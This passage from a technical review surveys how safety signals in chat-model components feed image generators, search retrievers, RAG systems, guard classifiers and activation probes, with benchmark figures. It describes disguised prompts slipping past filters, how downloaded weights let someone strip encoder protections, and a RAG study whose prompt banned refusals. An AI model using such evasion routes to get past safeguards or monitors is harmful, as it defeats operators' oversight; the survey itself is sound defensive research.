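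The paired prompts differ in what the picture should contain, so the direction may represent less blood and more clothing rather than a judgement that the request is harmful. The method worked at least as well with T5-XXL, which isn't a chat model and never learned to refuse. The result is good evidence that a generator receives information about harmful content, but not that the chat model's safety training is responsible.

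The direction can also come from a model other than the generator's own encoder. Poppi and colleagues computed one in Llama-3.1-8B and translated it with a linear mapping fitted on harmless text. In Qwen-Image, the translated direction lowered the unsafe share to 17.1%, almost as much as the encoder's own direction did.

### Does the encoder's refusal training change the pictures?

No published experiment seems to compare a generator whose encoder has had refusal training with an otherwise identical one whose encoder has not. The closest result is in *From Latents to Wires*, where Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered only the text encoder of FLUX.2 klein 4B. With the same prompt and starting noise, the generator stopped substituting ordinary clothing for the nudity the prompt requested.

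The encoder can evidently affect whether klein draws what a prompt asks for. Klein reads nothing above layer 27, so the cause must lie at or below that layer. Jin and colleagues call the original behaviour a refusal, but their result covers a single prompt and doesn't show that refusal training produced it. An encoder without such training might represent the request much the same way, and the generator might draw clothes because nearly all the people in its training pictures wore them.

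A proper test would be to train two small generators on the same pictures, one using a chat model as its encoder and the other using that chat model's base model. If refusal training matters, the first should produce less harmful content from the same harmful prompts. Putting the base model into a finished generator would take less compute, but the result would be harder to interpret because the generator would receive states unlike those it was trained on.

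### When the chat model rewrites the prompt

FLUX.2 dev has an optional feature, caption upsampling, in which the chat model expands a short prompt into a more detailed one before the generator draws it. To write the new prompt, the chat model has to run all its layers and choose words from the output of the last one. This brings its full depth back into use, which may restore its ability to refuse.

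If the chat model refuses at this stage, software that doesn't check for refusals would pass "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to the encoder as the new prompt, and the generator would draw something from those words. The user would get neither the harmful picture nor an explanation. The chat model might also tone the request down without refusing, or add detail that makes the picture more harmful. No one seems to have published a test of any of these outcomes.

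Rewriting is a weak safeguard because it is off unless the user sets a temperature for it (Hugging Face recommends 0.15). The documented klein pipelines don't have the setting. A company that runs a generator as a service could make rewriting compulsory, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it off.

### Filtering the training data and the prompts

Since the chat model doesn't refuse, developers have to put safeguards elsewhere. The earliest place is the training data, where the first of Qwen-Image's seven filtering stages removes sexual, violent and other offensive pictures. Qwen-Image evidently can still make many such pictures, because it had the highest share of unsafe pictures among the four generators in the table above. The exact percentage is uncertain, since it depends on automatic detectors and the I2P benchmark contains many harmless prompts.

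A filter can also check the prompt before the generator starts. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three such filters on prompts for nudity and violence, many of them disguised. They set each filter to block 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. A classifier that reads only the text caught 25% of the unsafe prompts. Latent Guard, which works on the text encoder's output, caught about 40 to 43%, as did GuardT2I, which translates that output back into words and checks them.

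Prompt filters also stop legitimate requests. On harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the text classifier blocked 38%, GuardT2I 26% to 33% and Latent Guard 14% to 16%, depending on the generator. Filters that check finished pictures avoid the problem of disguised wording, but they act only after the system has done all the computation needed to produce the picture.

### Retraining the text encoder

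Another approach changes the encoder so that an unsafe prompt no longer produces the vectors that lead to an unsafe picture. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, fine-tuned the encoder on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts and left the image network alone. Writing E for the original encoder and E′ for the new one, training minimises

average of ‖E′(s) − E(s)‖ + 0.2 × average of |cos(E′(u), E(u))|

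where s runs over safe prompts and u over unsafe ones. The first term keeps the embeddings of safe prompts where they were. The second is smallest when the new embedding of an unsafe prompt is perpendicular to the old one. For example, moving an unsafe prompt from (3, 4) to (4, −3) reduces its cosine from 1 to 0 without changing its length. Training doesn't specify what the new embedding should mean, only that it should point somewhere else.

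In Stable Diffusion v1.4, SafeText removed 98.7% to 99.4% of the exposed body parts that a detector had found in pictures from plainly worded prompts, and at least 98.4% for three kinds of disguised prompts. It changed the pictures for safe prompts much less than six other methods did (0.21 to 0.22 on a scale of visual difference, against 0.50 to 0.67). On five other generators, it removed at least 90% of the exposed body parts.

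These figures cover only nudity, and an irrelevant or spoiled picture counts as a success. Two of the three attacks built their prompts with a substitute encoder instead of the retrained one. The third, SneakyPrompt, adapted its prompts to the retrained model, so the 98.4% removal rate against SneakyPrompt is the most convincing attack result.

Developers are still working on this approach. *TEA* (2026) fine-tunes the text encoder to resist disguised requests for explicit pictures. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes methods that move each unsafe prompt towards the embedding of a matching safe one. Because the target is the embedding of a safe prompt rather than an arbitrary point, the generator has a definite scene to draw.

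Hu and colleagues tested only generators from the Stable Diffusion family, whose encoders aren't chat models. The method could in principle work on Qwen3 in FLUX.2 klein, but the training would have to change the states at layers 9, 18 and 27. It would also be easy to undo, because klein's generator was trained with the ordinary, publicly available Qwen3. Anyone running the weights could load that version again and remove the protection without reducing picture quality.

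### Stopping a picture partway

Information about harmful content also shows up in the image network itself, early enough to stop the process. The detector that Li, Wu and colleagues propose, called CSTI, uses a calculation that many generators already make. In classifier-free guidance, the image network runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and the generator exaggerates the difference to follow the prompt more closely. CSTI takes the activations H from a middle layer in both runs and subtracts them:

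D = H(with prompt) − H(without prompt)

It does this at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. For each of the layer's channels, it records the average of D over the picture and its typical size (the root mean square). A linear classifier turns these numbers into a risk score, and after step 15 the system stops or continues. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each generator and each type of content, using 144 examples of the unsafe concept and 256 harmless ones, with no disguised prompts.

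With the false alarm rate at 5%, CSTI's average catch rate for unsafe prompts ranged from 92.4% to 95.8% across five generators. Stopping at step 15 saved 61% to 72% of the time needed for a full picture. Using step 5 alone, CSTI caught 88% of prompts for nudity and 85% for violence. The best average was for Z-Image, the only one of the five generators with a chat model as its encoder, so the signal is also present in that design. The lowest rate on any one set of prompts was 78%, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with prompts disguised by a method called MMA-Diffusion.

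On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CSTI wrongly blocked 5.3% of the harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it blocked 8.3%. The prompt filters wrongly blocked far more, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because CSTI had trained on 200 examples from the same benchmark, while methods that are harder to retrain ran in their released form.

The method also depends on the second run without the prompt. Some generators that have had extra training to work in a few steps no longer use this run. According to Hugging Face, the versions of FLUX.2 klein with this training ignore the guidance setting. CSTI would have to add the extra run for them, and with only four steps, it could save much less time.

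## Search systems built from chat models

Search engines can also run on a chat model's hidden states. Like image generators, they don't use the model to write a reply, so a harmful query returns a list of documents instead of a refusal. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 klein use the chat model's weights unchanged, but developers of search models usually retrain the weights, which could weaken any effects of the model's safety training.

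### Turning a chat model into an embedding model

An embedding model gives each text a single vector, its embedding, and gives texts with related meanings similar vectors. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, make one out of an existing language model in three steps:

1. They let every token attend to the whole text instead of only to earlier tokens.
2. They hide some tokens and train the model to predict them from the words on both sides. Most models need this because the first step alone disrupts them. The average score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MTEB, a collection of 56 embedding tests, fell from 44.0 to 30.6.
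3. They train the model contrastively, making the embeddings of matching texts more alike and those of other texts less alike. In the version without labelled data, the match for a sentence is the same sentence, processed again with different parts of the network randomly switched off.

These steps raised Llama's score to 56.2. Further contrastive training raised it to 64.9, using about 1.5 million labelled examples that include similar-looking texts that don't match. Averaging the token states into one vector worked better for LLM2Vec than other pooling methods.

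A search system embeds its documents in advance, embeds each query as it arrives, and ranks the documents by cosine similarity. Suppose the query "keeping basil alive indoors" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). All the vectors here have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products:

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Caring for herbs on a windowsill | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
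| A pesto recipe | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| Mending a bicycle tyre | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 |

The system returns the herb guide first. Contrastive training aims for this order. Writing s(q, d) for the similarity of query q and passage d, and d⁺ for the matching passage, the usual loss is

−log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the passages and τ is a constant. With τ at 0.1, the fraction is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. Training can lower it by moving the query towards the herb guide or away from the pesto recipe.

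### Why a ranking can't contain a refusal

A search system always ranks some document first. An operator can set a minimum score, but the score only measures relevance, so a harmful passage that answers the query exactly will pass.

Even a strong refusal signal in the query's embedding might change nothing. Call the signal u and add it to the query:

(q + u)·d = q·d + u·d

If u·d is about the same for every passage, the ranking stays the same. Rescaling the query to length 1 doesn't change the ranking either, because it divides every score by the same number. The signal can affect the ranking only if harmful passages differ from others along u, and the contrastive loss does not reward such a difference. If a harmful query and a passage that answers it were a matching pair in training, the loss would pull them together like any other pair.

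### Six retrievers and 520 harmful queries

BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, measured how readily search models find harmful text. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct write a document for each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and used Llama Guard to check that the documents were harmful. They then cut the documents into 1,796 passages of at most 100 tokens and mixed these with passages from the English Wikipedia.

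The study tested two older retrievers, DPR and Contriever, and four built on large language models. Two of the four, LLM2Vec and Promptriever, started from the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A relevant passage is one written for that particular query. The last column gives results on Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual questions.

| Retriever | Relevant harmful passage ranked first | Relevant harmful passage in top five | Any harmful passage ranked first | Natural Questions, answer ranked first |
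|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16.0% | 34.4% | 43.1% | 44.5% |
| Contriever | 50.2% | 71.9% | 90.8% | 40.6% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.3% | 81.9% | 99.0% | 50.9% |
| NV-Embed | 59.0% | 78.5% | 97.5% | 59.6% |
| Promptriever | 49.2% | 78.1% | 99.4% | 50.2% |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.7% | 78.5% | 93.8% | 62.7% |

The two retrievers with safety-trained backbones ranked a relevant harmful passage first for 55% of queries on average, compared with 56% for the other two retrievers built on language models. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy conclude that safety training transfers poorly to search. The figures support this, but the four retrievers also differ in training data and method, which could hide a small benefit from safety training.

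The study also reports that retrievers which do well on harmless questions do well on harmful ones, but this holds only loosely. DPR beat Contriever on Natural Questions but found relevant harmful passages a third as often, probably because its training on Wikipedia questions biased it toward passages in that style.

The rates depend heavily on the corpus. Each harmful document was written for its query, and the only other documents came from an encyclopedia with few step-by-step guides, so a search of the open web would probably find a close match less often. On the other hand, a passage written for a different query counts as irrelevant even if it would help. AdvBench has 24 requests about bombs, and a guide written for one may well help with another.

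More detailed queries gave the user finer control over which passage the system retrieved. For each of 50 harmful requests, the researchers generated ten passages, such as bomb designs using different materials, and a detailed query to pick out each one. Promptriever placed the intended passage at an average rank of about 2.

### Retraining, pooling or the missing reply?

Search systems built from chat models never refuse because they don't generate replies, but this doesn't explain why safety training fails to push harmful passages down the ranking. Contrastive retraining might have erased the relevant signals, or pooling might have diluted them. For example, if a refusal signal is at one template token, averaging over 20 tokens gives it a weight of one twentieth.

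BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy can't tell these explanations apart, because they tested finished retrievers and didn't vary the layer, pooling or training of any one model. Depth alone is an unlikely cause, since embedding models often read the last layer.

Research on instruction following makes retraining a plausible cause. Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) found in *Promptriever* that ordinary search training leaves a model largely unable to follow instructions about which documents count as relevant. On a scale where 0 means that instructions make no difference and 100 means that the model follows them perfectly, a standard retriever built on Llama 2 scored −3.1. Adding about 490,000 training queries with detailed instructions, along with passages that matched the query but violated the instruction, raised the score to 11.2. Evidently, an embedding can lose an ability that the training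 loss doesn't reward, and suitable training can restore some of it.

Weller and colleagues also applied the same recipe to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version was slightly worse at following instructions (9.8 against 11.3), but it held up much better when the instructions changed, scoring 57.8 against 41.6 on the worst of ten prompts. So some effects of post-training may remain in the retriever. Running these two retrievers on the harmful queries would directly test whether the effects of safety training remain too.

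### Embedding the reply instead of the query

The most developed attempt at a safer embedding model tries to put the refusal into the vector. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Vec-Gen*, keep the chat model's weights frozen and add ten special tokens after the query. Two small added networks turn the last-layer states of these tokens into an embedding. Training makes this embedding match the one that an ordinary LLM2Vec model gives to the chat model's own reply:

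loss = ‖e(reply) − ê(query)‖² + reconstruction loss

The second term trains the tokens to hold enough information for the chat model to reproduce its reply. The system never writes the reply in use, but the embedding of a question about polar bears should resemble that of an answer about the Arctic, and the embedding of a request for a fraud tutorial should resemble that of a refusal.

The method reduced harmful retrieval by 16% to 23% across four sizes of Qwen3. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a relevant harmful passage appeared in the top five for 45.0% of queries, against 54.2% for the LLM2Vec version of the same model. Weaker search doesn't explain the drop, because the score on ordinary retrieval rose slightly, from 42.7 to 43.3. But 45.0% is still high, and well above the 31.5% of the smallest ordinary LLM2Vec model, which is worse at retrieval overall.

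The gain may be modest partly because the refusals mention the topic of the request. A refusal to explain fraud is still a text about fraud, so its embedding stays fairly close to those of fraud guides. The gain may also be limited because the system embeds each document with an instruction to summarise it. If the chat model would refuse to summarise a harmful passage, the query and the passage could both end up near the same refusal.

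Safety also depends on which model's replies the embedding learns to predict. When the researchers trained the Qwen3-4B version on replies from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it retrieved more harmful passages than the ordinary LLM2Vec models. The frozen weights were the same, so a safety-trained backbone is not enough on its own. The method also changes which tokens the system reads and what the embedding represents, so it doesn't isolate the damage done by contrastive training. Still, it shows that a chat model's last layer can supply a somewhat safer embedding without changing the model's weights.

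Operators would give up a lot of search quality by using LLM2Vec-Gen. A version of LLM2Vec built on the same 8-billion-parameter model but trained on labelled pairs scored 55.2 on ordinary retrieval, 12 points more than LLM2Vec-Gen.

*ShieldCLIP* (2026) trains safety directly into CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, so that the embeddings of unsafe queries land near those of harmless items. When the query was an unsafe picture and the candidates included both safe and unsafe captions, the top result was harmful for 21% to 23% of queries on two versions of one benchmark and for at most 0.4% on three collections of real pictures. CLIP isn't a chat model, so this is evidence that developers can train safety into a ranking, but it doesn't show that a ranking can inherit safety from a chat model.

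### Giving the passages to a chat model

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chat model writes an answer from the search results. This adds a component that can refuse harmful requests. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct up to ten passages chosen by NV-Embed, most of them harmful. All three models gave harmful answers more often with passages than without. When Llama-3 was given ten passages, 67% of its answers were harmful, according to Llama Guard.

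That figure overstates the risk in an ordinary product. The prompt was itself a jailbreak, because it required the models to always fulfil the request and banned stock refusals and words such as "sorry" and "cannot". The answers without passages probably came from the same prompt. If so, the passages still caused the increase, but the result applies to models already instructed to comply.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the effects of different documents. They used 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and supplied the documents themselves so that search quality couldn't affect the results. The table shows how often each model answered the harmful questions correctly.

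| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Automatic safety judges gave similar results. Every model produced the most harmful answers when its context contained the answer and the fewest when it was given random documents. This counts against the conclusion of *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) that the presence of retrieved text alone is the main cause. With random documents, the models may only have reported that the documents didn't contain the answer, so the low figures don't prove that the models became more cautious.

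Documents without the answer made Qwen's answers clearly more harmful and Phi's slightly more so, but not those of the other three models. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) compared eleven models and found that even a safe model with safe documents can give unsafe answers. The newer results suggest that this depends on the model.

### Where a safeguard belongs

A ranking model is a poor place for the only safeguard. If it steers harmful queries towards other documents, users get bad results without knowing why, and moderators looking for dangerous posts get the same bad results as people who want to follow them. Embeddings also have uses beyond search, and one MTEB test measures how well they separate toxic comments from harmless ones. A model that gave every harmful text the same "refused" vector could not be used to distinguish kinds of harm. LLM2Vec-Gen avoids this,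 since its embeddings of different harmful queries are only slightly more alike than embeddings of the queries themselves (an average cosine similarity of 0.67 against 0.61).

Filtering the corpus makes more sense for a system that shows documents directly. The operator checks each document once, and no rewording of a query can retrieve a passage that isn't there. Filtering would also help users with harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that harmful text among the retrieved passages can make a chat model refuse a benign request. But a filter can't remove everything that could do harm without also removing much legitimate reference material. Indira Saravanan and Fraser assembled 987 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles answer, 304 of them about explosives.

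A query filter can stop a plainly harmful request before the search starts and, unlike the ranking, can return a written refusal. But it can miss disguised requests, as the prompt filters on image generators can.

In a RAG system, the final answer is the most informative thing to check because it shows what the chat model did with the documents. Checking it would also catch harmful answers built from harmless passages, which a corpus filter can't do. The check's reliability depends on the judge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe when at least two of three classifiers flagged it, but some answers that correctly supplied the harmful information still passed as safe.

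## Safety classifiers cut from the middle of a language model

Some products use a language model only to judge whether a text is harmful. Recognition of harmful text appears in the early and middle layers, and these products don't require a refusal, so they can discard the upper layers. Unlike ordinary depth pruning, this removes only layers above the classifier, which never affect its score.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

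Developers usually label prompts and responses for safety with a guard model, a separate language model fine-tuned for the task. Most open guard models are generative, meaning they write the label as text. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), the generative version of Qwen3Guard writes a safety label (safe, unsafe or controversial), a harm category and, for responses, a label for whether the assistant refused.

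The upper layers put the verdict into a form that the output matrix can turn into words, and much of that work is unnecessary for a yes-or-no judgement. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that the final layers of ordinary language models have the highest density of neurons that suppress particular tokens. These neurons may rule out invalid words or adjust the model's confidence. A guard needs very few words, and Meta's compact guard uses only 20 of its 128,000 possible tokens. Meta therefore cut the output matrix from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000 (*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, 2024).

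Middle layers work less well for generating free text than for classification. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) describes output heads trained briefly for intermediate layers of Mistral 7B. About halfway up the model, the trained head's top word matched the full model's only 30.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the original output head applied at the same layer.

For a one-word verdict, the guard's output step is itself a linear classifier. If h is the final state and w is the output matrix's row for a word, the guard compares the two logits:

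z(unsafe) − z(safe) = (w_unsafe − w_safe) · h

A probe makes the same kind of calculation, but its developers can choose which layer it reads and train new weights. It also needs only one pass through the model, whereas a generative guard needs another pass for each additional token it writes. Some guards write out their reasoning first, which adds many more passes. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared guards trained on the same data with and without reasoning, and the reasoning did not improve accuracy.

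### A linear classifier on a shortened model

Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, removed the output head from several small models and trained a linear classifier on the hidden state after each layer in turn. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the classifier had 897 learned parameters, and the model's own weights stayed the same.

They tested two tasks. For unsafe content, they mixed 2,500 harmful prompts from the SALAD dataset with 2,500 ordinary ones from real chatbot conversations. The other task was prompt injection, which they define as any attempt to change the behaviour that a chatbot's system prompt lays down. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are truly unsafe) with recall R (the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags):

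F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A classifier with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.62. The figures below are averages of the F1 scores for the two classes, weighted by class size. The last column gives the number of training examples the classifier needed to beat GPT-4o, which scored 0.82 on unsafe content and 0.92 on prompt injection.

| Task and model | Best layer | F1, best layer | F1, last layer | Examples to beat GPT-4o, best layer / last layer |
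|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12 of 24 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 15 / 35 |
| Unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 1B | 7 of 16 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 55 / 15 |
| Unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 15 or 55 / 35 |
| Prompt injection, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12 of 24 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 55 / 1,000 |
| Prompt injection, ProtectAI DeBERTa v3 | 10 of 12 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 75 / 2,000 |

(The paper gives both 15 and 55 for Llama Guard 3 8B.)

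Discarding the upper layers clearly did not harm detection. The evidence that it improved detection is weaker, because the gains in F1 are small and Sawtell and colleagues compared the layers on the test set. Middle layers needed far fewer training examples to detect prompt injection, but Llama Guard 3 1B needed more at layer 7 than at its last layer. No layer was consistently best for sorting unsafe prompts into detailed categories.

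The classifiers also scored well above the two complete Llama Guard models, which reached 0.65 and 0.71 on unsafe content when used normally. But the classifiers had trained on examples from the same sources as the test, and the guards had not been adapted to those sources. The safe and unsafe prompts also came from different collections, so a classifier could do well by recognising the style of each collection. On prompt injection, a classifier on the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 0.96, which suggests that surface wording was enough to classify most of the test examples.

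Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show that such scores can mislead. They trained probes on the first, middle or last layer of three chat models to separate one harmful dataset from one harmless dataset. On new examples from the same two datasets, the probes were 94% to 100% accurate at every depth, and a simple classifier that counted words did nearly as well. On AdvBench, a harmful dataset the probes had not seen, they caught only 23% to 46% of the requests. Because first-layer probes also did well on the familiar datasets, high accuracy there can't show that the middle layers represent harm better.

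### Judging an agent's whole record

An AI agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, may do harm that isn't visible in any single message. For example, paying an invoice is unsafe if the user only asked the agent to check it. TACIT, which Jiao and Anderson introduce in *Agent Safety From Within*, therefore evaluates the complete record of a task, known as a trajectory. The trajectory includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions, and all messages, tool calls and results.

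The simplest version works as follows:

1. It formats the trajectory with Qwen3-4B's chat template and runs it through the model once, without generating any text.
2. At layer 22, it joins the last token's state to the average of all the tokens' states. Each has 2,560 numbers, so the result has 5,120.
3. It rescales each number using its average and spread in the training data.
4. It computes the probability of harm as s = σ(u · x + c), where x is the rescaled vector, u and c are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as unsafe.

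A more complex readout selects the most informative dimensions from many layers, joins them and passes them to a second classifier. The final version averages several such classifiers.

The data come from six benchmarks with 9,487 trajectories, 3,996 of them unsafe. Jiao and Anderson reserved a fifth for testing and kept trajectories with the same scenario and request in the same part of the split. They measured macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories, scaled from 0 to 100.

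On validation data, the score from reading a single layer rose to 80.9 at layer 22 of 36, then fell to 79.0 at the last layer. Reading many layers scored 85.3 using layers up to 22 and 86.2 using the full model, so the upper layers still helped a little when combined with the rest. Based on the layer count, removing them would save about 39% of the forward pass, though the paper does not time the shortened model. The differences in score are small, so the main reason to cut at layer 22 is to save compute.

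The difference looks much larger in the comparison with guard models. The last column shows TACIT's results when it was trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth.

| System | Macro-F1, test portions of all six | Same, with the guard's cut-off adjusted to each benchmark | Macro-F1, benchmark left out of TACIT's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 54.4 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.2 | 60.9 | 51.8 |
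| AgentDoG-4B, a guard for agents | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, one layer of Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | – | 62.6 |
| TACIT, many layers of Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | – | 65.7 |

Most of TACIT's lead evidently comes from training on the same benchmarks. Without that advantage, the single-layer probe was only 1.5 points ahead of AgentDoG, and the version built on Llama-3.1-8B scored below AgentDoG (58.3 against 61.1). Qwen3-4B, fully fine-tuned on TACIT's training data to write its verdict as text, scored 84.2, which is better than the single-layer probe and slightly worse than the many-layer readout. A frozen model can therefore match a fine-tuned one with much less training, but reading a single middle layer isn't enough.

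TACIT is also faster, taking 40 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with 53 for AgentDoG, which generates two tokens, and 215 for Qwen3Guard, which generates about 13.

Jiao and Anderson's best evidence that information is lost before the output is a test on 180 pairs of trajectories that differ only in the description of one tool. In one pair, an agent passes a user's password to a tool whose two inputs are named "username" and "password". In the unsafe version, the inputs are named "u" and "p" and have no descriptions, so nothing shows which one is for the password. The guards' verdicts ranked the unsafe version higher no more often than chance. A direction in their intermediate layers ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. The same edit to a tool the agent never used had almost no effect on the ranking, so the signal concerns the tool in use,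 although it may indicate a vague description more than real danger.

A middle layer is less useful for detecting harm in single messages. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on each layer of Qwen3-4B using seven content-safety benchmarks. Probes on the best middle layers scored about 79, above the last layer but below the guard model Qwen3Guard-4B, which scored 83.4. Only a classifier that combined all the layers beat the guard model, scoring 86.7.

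### When a classifier reads only the last layer

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, feed the last token's state from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B to a six-layer classifier, which by their count has 12.6 million parameters. The classifier's F1 was 99.1 on plain prompts from WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0. The published F1 scores for the guard model WildGuard are 84.4 on BeaverTails and 81.9 on AEGIS 2.0.

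The final layer evidently still contains plenty of information about harm. But Khatri and colleagues tested no other layer, so their results don't show whether a shortened model would do as well. They intend the classifier to run alongside the model that answers the user, which has to run all its layers anyway. As a stand-alone filter, the same design would have to run all 32 layers just to classify the text, even though fewer might be enough.

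Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information is linearly separable, but they never trained a linear classifier. Their classifier's six layers may recover information that the final layer holds in a form that is hard to use. If so, a much smaller classifier might perform as well from an earlier layer. The near-perfect WildJailbreak score also excludes the dataset's disguised prompts, although the paper presents disguised attacks as its main concern.

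### Why the best layer moves

The best depth depends partly on what the classifier has to detect. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) compares two kinds of probe in the same models. Harmful behaviour was easiest to read at layers 32 to 48, while the models' self-assessments were readable with an AUC above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. A probe placed too early may also pick up the wrong property. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a layer-8 probe separated two harmless text collections from each other (AUC 0.866) better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts (0.643). At layer 16, the AUC for harm was 0.933.

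Training can also move the best layer. When Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned their models to write "safe" or "unsafe", the probe's best layer on validation data moved from 22 to 33 in Qwen3-4B and from 16 to 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. We would expect this because the fine-tuning directly rewards a final state that separates the two verdicts. The Llama Guard models had also been trained to write verdicts, but their middle layers still worked best in Sawtell and colleagues' test. Perhaps their last layers had become specific to Meta's definition of unsafe content, which the new dataset didn't share.

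The depth a classifier needs may also depend on the input. Five layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B were enough for an F1 of 0.95 on plain SALAD prompts. On disguised SALAD prompts, *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports accuracy of 76% in shallow layers and 93% in later ones. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) offers stronger evidence from a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin trained probes on 16 of 17 datasets, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Average accuracy was 81.8% at the last layer and 71.6% at layer 19 (counting from zero), about 60% of the way up. Most of that gap comes from BIPIA, a large dataset of malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. Accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1% at the last layer and 7.4% at layer 19. Layer 19 did slightly better on HarmBench's direct requests.

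The probes read only the last token of the user's message, and information about a hidden instruction may need more layers to reach that token. The fixed cut-off could also have caused part of the drop. Either way, an operator who chose layer 19 because it worked on direct requests would have missed nearly all the hidden instructions.

### Choosing a layer without fitting to the test

When a layer is chosen for having the highest test score, that score tends to overstate its true accuracy, because part of it is luck. Suppose 36 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test has 200 texts. Chance typically moves each score by about 2.8 percentage points, so if the layers' errors were independent, the best would score around 86%. Neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

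Random validation splits solve this problem but not the one that Wang, Wei and colleagues found, because every split contains text from the same sources. Fomin's last-layer probe had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. A sounder procedure treats whole datasets as the unit:

1. Set one dataset aside for the final test.
2. At each layer, train on all but one of the remaining datasets, score the probe on the omitted one, and rotate until each has had a turn.
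3. Choose the earliest layer whose average is close to the best.
4. Retrain at that layer on all the remaining datasets, and run the final test once.

Jiao and Anderson selected TACIT's settings in much this way for the last column of the table above. Preferring an earlier layer makes sense when the aim is to shorten the model, and *TRACE* (2026) uses this preference to break exact ties. Tie-breaking rules matter most when the data are easy. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), probes with 100 examples per class had a validation AUC of about 1 at every strength of regularisation, so the tie-breaking rule determined which probe the researchers used.

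The token position needs to be chosen the same way as the layer. At the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, moving from the user's last token to the final template token raised the accuracy of Fomin's classifier on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0%, but lowered it from 71.4% to 29.1% on a set of malicious emails.

Even a classifier that reads a well-chosen layer needs a cut-off suited to the texts it will screen. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a cut-off that blocked 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. Before launch, an operator can run the classifier on a sample of its own harmless traffic to see how much the cut-off blocks.

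## Probes on the activations of deployed models

The classifiers in the previous section run a model only to judge a text. A company can instead attach a probe to the model that answers its users and read the hidden states it already computes. This adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Google has put probes into Gemini, and Anthropic uses one to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

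Since the whole model runs anyway, developers can choose whichever layer, or combination of layers, gives the best warning.

### From token scores to an alert

Let xⱼ be the hidden state of token j at the chosen layer. A linear probe gives the token a score

sⱼ = w · xⱼ + b

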